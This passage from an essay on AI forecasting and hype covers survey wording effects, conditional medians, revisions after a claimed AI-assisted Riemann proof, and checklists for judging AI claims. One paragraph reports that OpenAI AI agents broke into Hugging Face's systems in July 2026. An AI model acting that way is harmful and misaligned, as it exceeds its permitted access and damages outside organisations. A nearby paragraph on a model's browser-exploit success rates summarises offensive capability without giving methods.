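In 2023, the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations were 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The wording may have led respondents to picture an abstract machine when asked about "every task", and surgeons and shop assistants when asked about occupations. Those asked about occupations also had to consider several particular jobs before giving a date for all of them.

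The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The second group's answers consistently implied later dates. Respondents with well-formed beliefs would have given the same forecast either way, so many were probably working out their views as they answered.

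Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2016 researchers from Asia predicted high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74, so a different mix of nationalities could have changed the overall estimate by decades. Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. Respondents know a great deal about building AI, but that doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting when it will reach human level. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and no one has had that kind of practice at predicting human-level AI.

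The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

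A median date with an assumption attached is a conditional median, and it is easy to misreport. It does not mean that the experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. Treating the two median answers as one person's view gives

$$P(\text{AGI by 2050}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The overall chance would reach 50% later, when the cumulative conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

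Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website, gave much earlier dates. In late July 2026 their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weakly general AI must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. The general AI system must, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from its parts, so the 2032 date is a forecast about robots' dexterity as well as reasoning. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, unlike a random sample of researchers, and some leave old predictions in place for months.

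### Revisions after the mathematics of November 2026

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved can also be scored. In July 2026 Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement it still predicted about 2035, according to thezvi, who warns that some of the predictions behind the 2035 estimate were out of date. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won.

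In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind, progress through a predictable amount of work, from insight, which depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians could state exactly without being able to say when anyone would prove it. If human-level AI needs new ideas, its arrival is even harder to date, because nobody can list the ideas it needs.

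Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has held an unusually steady view. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports his December 2025 forecast, which gave that chance by 2028. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. It would have to pass a broad set of tests and then survive months of attempts by human teams to find a weakness. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028 and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

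On 25 November he revised his forecast. Inc. Russia reports that he raised the probability from 50% to 65%, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the timeline he revised as nearly two decades old. If he was still talking about minimal AGI, this was a moderate revision. The odds rose from even to about 1.9 to 1, which is what Bayes' rule gives for evidence about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't.

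Some prediction markets moved much further. The price of a contract on whether anyone would resolve P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which multiplied the odds by at least 19. Thezvi thought the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction.

A moderate revision seems easier to defend for AGI, which requires far more than proving theorems. The other results of that month were also less secure. VentureBeat's list includes a theory of quantum gravity that physicists still contest. It also lists Anthropic's proof about the complexity of algebraic computations. The proof passed Lean's check, but Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the intended claims.

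Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis had already revised his dates several times. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces them from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May, to 2028 or 2029 in the autumn. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. New evidence can produce several revisions in the same direction, but a forecaster who expects the next one to be earlier too should make it now, because the reasons for expecting it are already evidence for an earlier date. Hassabis also admitted that he used some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and economists, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts.

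### Why failed dates always look too early

Until human-level AI arrives, the only error anyone can observe in a predicted date is that it was too early. A prediction of 1990 was plainly wrong by 1991, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2200 is too late.

Suppose 100 people each predict a different year from 1980 to 2079, and the machine arrives in 2030. Fifty predictions were too early, 49 were too late and one was right, so the group had no real bias. Yet a researcher checking at the end of 2012 would have found that all 33 predictions whose dates had passed were too early. For the same reason, the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database don't show that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early. Armstrong and Sotala thought it worrying that the failed predictions clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest, but a twenty-year prediction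 made in 2005 had not had time to fail, as one made in the 1960s had.

Narrower milestones avoid this problem once they have been reached. Forecasters' dates for success at competition mathematics, the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis were too late. Their dates for high scores on software repairs and altered pictures were too early, as were Musk's for driverless cars. Even these cases are not a random sample, but they rule out a simple correction, such as doubling or halving every forecast of the time remaining.

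The record supports a wide range of dates. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a change of wording moved the 2023 answer by 69 years. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 2% or 98% chance of arriving by 2030 is claiming far more precision than any group surveyed or scored so far has shown.

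## Checklists for judging claims, and the interests behind claims

Few people who read that AI has overtaken scientists can rerun the test or look inside the model. They can still ask what evidence supports the claim and who gains if they believe it. Several researchers have published questions or procedures to help.

### Five sets of criteria

In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed six questions about any newly announced system:

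1. Leaving the rhetoric aside, what did the system actually do?
2. How general is the result?
3. Can people try the system on their own examples?
4. If someone says it beats humans, which humans, and by how much?
5. How far does success at this task take us towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is it, for instance on other data?

The fourth question applies to every claim about human-level AI. The fifth is the weakest, because people who disagree about what genuine AI is will answer it differently for the same result. All six questions are about existing systems, so they don't help much in judging a predicted date.

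In 2022, after examining more than 50 news articles, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list, for journalists and their readers, of eighteen pitfalls in reporting on AI. The pitfalls include illustrating stories about software with pictures of humanoid robots, repeating a company's advertising terms, treating its researchers as neutral parties, giving accuracy figures with no margin of error, and attributing limitations only to "sceptics". Of these checklists, this one pays the most attention to who is speaking, but nearly all its pitfalls make AI look better than it is. A reporter could avoid most of them while presenting a two-year-old failure as current or faithfully describing a flawed benchmark.

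Armstrong and colleagues divide predictions into dated forecasts, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("if someone does this, it will work") and general statements about the field, such as claims that AI is impossible. They also look at whether the predictor relied on a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement.

The next step is to restate the prediction so that an observation could prove it wrong. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out AI. It is not clear how anyone could test that claim, but Armstrong and colleagues extract from it the weaker prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference.

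They also suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the predictor's model would still hold. Robin Hanson's model, which projects the next economic revolution from the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, does badly on this test because a different climate, or less coal in Europe, could have changed those dates. Moore's law does better. METR's recent doubling rate might do worse than Moore's law if it depended on when developers turned to reinforcement learning. The test helps find hidden assumptions, but its result depends on which alternative histories the person applying it finds plausible.

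The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter by a panel that Rodney Brooks chaired. It contains no checklist, but it borrows a useful comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, who liken using the term "AI" to speaking a language with only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and container ships. Almost any statement about vehicles in that language would be true of only a few of them.

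The panel also surveyed the field, though only 36% of respondents chose to answer this part. Of those who did, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality. The panel concluded that they thought the perception was overblown, but someone who believed the public underrated AI would also have disagreed. A majority of them wanted a public record of predictions that somebody would check regularly, which would be a better basis for an error rate than famous quotations.

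Lin ends with three questions to ask of any claim about language models. Is the speaker describing the bare model, the finished product or some other level? Which distinction has the speaker blurred? What does restoring that distinction imply for testing, use and regulation? In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only two points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. An editor could have headlined a report of this trial "AI fails to help doctors" or "AI beats doctors". A later trial changed how the doctors and the model worked together, and the doctors' accuracy rose to at least 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin's questions are good for explaining such apparent contradictions, but applying them takes some technical knowledge,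 and they do not cover the speaker's interests.

The clearest agreement among the five sets is that a claim should specify which tasks a system can do, rather than describe a mind supposedly behind them. Several also call for a fair comparison with people, evidence from varied conditions, checks by outsiders, and a statement precise enough to be proved false.

### Altman on the smartest scientists

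At Adipec, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, Sam Altman said on 2 November 2026 that AI had mostly fallen short of the best scientists when the year began, but that "now it's mostly smarter than them", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. The National, whose editor-in-chief conducted the interview, gives almost the same wording in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). "Mostly smarter" could mean smarter on most tasks, in most attempts, or than most of those scientists. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* translated "mostly" into Bulgarian as "in most cases", which is more definite than what he said.

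Dir.bg says that Altman offered no specific evidence, which is a little unfair because he cited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in the same interview. But that result concerns one precisely stated math problem, where software could check the proof. It is weak evidence about whether AI can design a biology experiment or decide which anomaly in a physicist's data deserves attention.

Altman named no scientists and no test on which AI had beaten them. Lin cites a much narrower comparison, a 2024 study in which an AI system answered questions about the scientific literature with 85.2% precision, against 73.8% for doctoral-level experts who had the internet and up to a week for each set of questions. By that measure AI was "smarter than scientists" two years before Altman said so, but the study didn't show that it could run a laboratory.

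The evidence on broader research is much less favourable. The agents that worked on two open-ended research questions in 2026 produced papers that the original researchers rejected, though those agents used earlier models. Altman was more cautious about office work, saying only that AI could now do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs.

The word "smarter" is also a problem. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney say there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others. If so, "mostly smarter" means nothing until someone decides how much each task counts.

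Altman has used the word this way before. In February 2025 he told an audience in Berlin that he didn't expect to be smarter than GPT-5, and Digital Trends' *Sam Altman thinks GPT-5 will be smarter than him* complained that his criteria were unclear. He was more specific that October, when he said that GPT-5 was making "very small but real scientific breakthroughs", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans* (2025). The article also reports his prediction that AI would uncover new insights by 2026, which the year's results in mathematics confirmed.

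The claim about the smartest scientists could be made just as specific with a comparison that nobody has published. Leading researchers in several fields would supply 100 unpublished research questions, and a model and a leading specialist would each spend a month on every question. Judges would then choose the better report without knowing which was the model's. If the model won 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to say that it did better more often than not.

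Altman's statement was therefore hype. He could have said that AI systems had started to prove theorems that leading mathematicians could not. The Riemann hypothesis proof, announced 18 days later, strengthens that narrower claim but not the one about scientists in general.

### Why exaggeration recurs

On the day Altman spoke, OpenAI announced partnerships with Abu Dhabi's state oil company and the technology group G42. He had an obvious reason to impress his audience, but sociologists of technology explain such claims in a way that doesn't depend on any one sale.

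In the sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente and others have developed since the 1990s, a promise is part of how people build a technology. When a researcher says that something will be possible, funders set money aside for it, students choose the field, and rival companies join to avoid being left out. Soon the promise becomes a requirement for engineers. Moore's law, for example, held partly because chip makers and their suppliers planned their products around the expected rate of improvement.

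A promise can therefore improve its own chances of coming true and still be unlikely to come true. If an exciting forecast attracts enough money to raise a project's chance of success from 10% to 25%, the project will still probably fail. This theory explains why people make such promises, but it doesn't help readers tell which ones to believe, because promises that succeed and promises that fail both attract money.

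Competition for money also favours optimists, even if nobody lies. Suppose a product is ten years away, and ten founders make honest estimates that scatter around ten years with a standard deviation of three. The shortest of the ten estimates will typically be about five and a half years. If investors back the founder with the earliest date, the public will mostly hear from someone who has underestimated the difficulty.

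A company that has raised money on high expectations needs those expectations to last. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so its plans depend on customers buying far more AI than they do now. Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers were among the buyers of $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, so they also have an interest in expectations staying high.

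### What an interest can and cannot show

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion share options and 1.1 billion other share awards, so each extra dollar on the share price was worth about $2.9 billion to them. The day after trading began, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that he had messaged the company's head, Dario Amodei, about it a few days before the listing.

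Anthropic had already set its offer price of $83 on 18 November, so the announcement came too late to increase what the company raised. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that the shares fell as low as $76 by 24 November. Neither fact rules out that Anthropic timed the announcement to push up its shares, since most employees could not sell the bulk of theirs for months and might still have hoped for a later rise.

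Whatever the motive, it has no bearing on the proof. Independent mathematicians had checked the proof by the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Bayes' rule shows how much an interest should matter. If $T$ means that a claimed result is true and $A$ that the company announces it, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(\text{not } T \mid A)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \text{not } T)}$$

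Suppose a reader gives a result a 10% chance of being true before the company announces it, and the company would announce a true result 95% of the time. If it would announce a false one only 5% of the time, the announcement raises the reader's estimate to 68%. If money tempts it to announce a false one 40% of the time, the estimate rises only to 21%. If it were equally likely to announce true and false results, the estimate would stay at 10%. In these examples, the financial interest weakens the announcement as evidence for the claim but doesn't make it evidence against the claim.

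A claimant's interest hardly matters once a result has passed a good independent check. If a check passes 99% of true results and one false result in a thousand, the estimated probability that a passing result is true is above 99% for both the cautious company and the tempted one. The interest matters much more when outsiders cannot run such a check, as with Altman's remark about scientists or a company's private figures on its own productivity.

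Financial interest also doesn't reliably predict what somebody will say. The Week reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed talk of an AI singularity as "made up" in the summer of 2026. In September he declared that AGI had arrived, while still selling the same chips. Critics have interests too, since a reputation for scepticism can sell books and attract subscribers.

### Criticism that accepts the sales pitch

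In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims but presents the promised wonders as dangers. Warning that an unproven product is too powerful helps to advertise it. Vinsel's examples included critics of social media who assumed that its companies could control behaviour as effectively as their advertising suggested.

"AI Perception vs. Reality" gives an example of research that relied on a timetable from companies selling the technology. Social scientists studied what other jobs truck drivers could do once self-driving trucks replaced them, but the trucks did not arrive as soon as predicted. The researchers were wrong to treat the companies' timetable as settled when other problems also needed attention, though such research could still be useful later.

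It is fair to accuse a critic of criti-hype only if the critic has accepted a claimed AI ability without good evidence. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, a warning that agents might attack outside computers was based on a real incident rather than a sales pitch. The incident didn't support every larger warning, though. Riemer and Peter saw it as a gross security failure at OpenAI, not as a sign of an emerging superintelligence.

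### The same standard for sceptics

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman of New York University, who later joined Anthropic, argued that researchers trying to resist hype had begun to exaggerate the failures of language technology. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment that added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers kept citing this result as a weakness of current systems, although newer systems coped much better.

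Bowman worried that if experts told the public that AI barely works, governments and companies would not prepare for the harm that working systems can do, and people would stop trusting the experts once they tried the systems themselves. Researchers can still report failures if they say which model failed, when, and whether a better one was available. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers by 19% needs the same context, because it describes the tools of early 2025.

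Underclaiming also appears in official rules. Lin quotes policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The policies don't specify which tasks this covers or how it was measured. Lin suggests asking how reliably a given system does particular tasks, which would help an editor more than a general verdict about creativity.

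An online exchange in 2026 shows how hard it is to apply one standard to both sides. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into a full attack in 72% of attempts, compared with 1% for an earlier model. A writer who objected to credulous coverage pointed out that nearly all the successes used two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. The writer also suggested that Anthropic might have announced the unreleased model to build excitement before its stock market listing.

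The objection about the bugs was good, but quoting only the 4.4% would also mislead readers. That figure shows that the model's success depended heavily on two flaws, not that the model had barely improved. To measure the improvement fairly, an evaluator would have to test both models with the same bugs removed.

A critic replied that the writer had applied more rigour to the optimistic case than to the pessimistic one. The critic said that warning business customers that a product may be dangerous and publishing long documents about its faults are unusual ways to sell it. The critic added that prominent researchers had confidently described fundamental limits of language models for years, without much success, though this did not make them wrong. The critic also asked what research would convince the writer that the excitement was reasonable.

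When Altman and Elon Musk each said in the summer of 2026 that the singularity had arrived, Gary Marcus objected, according to The Week, that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He was right, but he also predicted that if any single moment ever deserves the name, it won't come this decade. He mentioned one possible meaning, technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. To make his prediction testable, he would have to say how anyone could recognise that such growth had begun.
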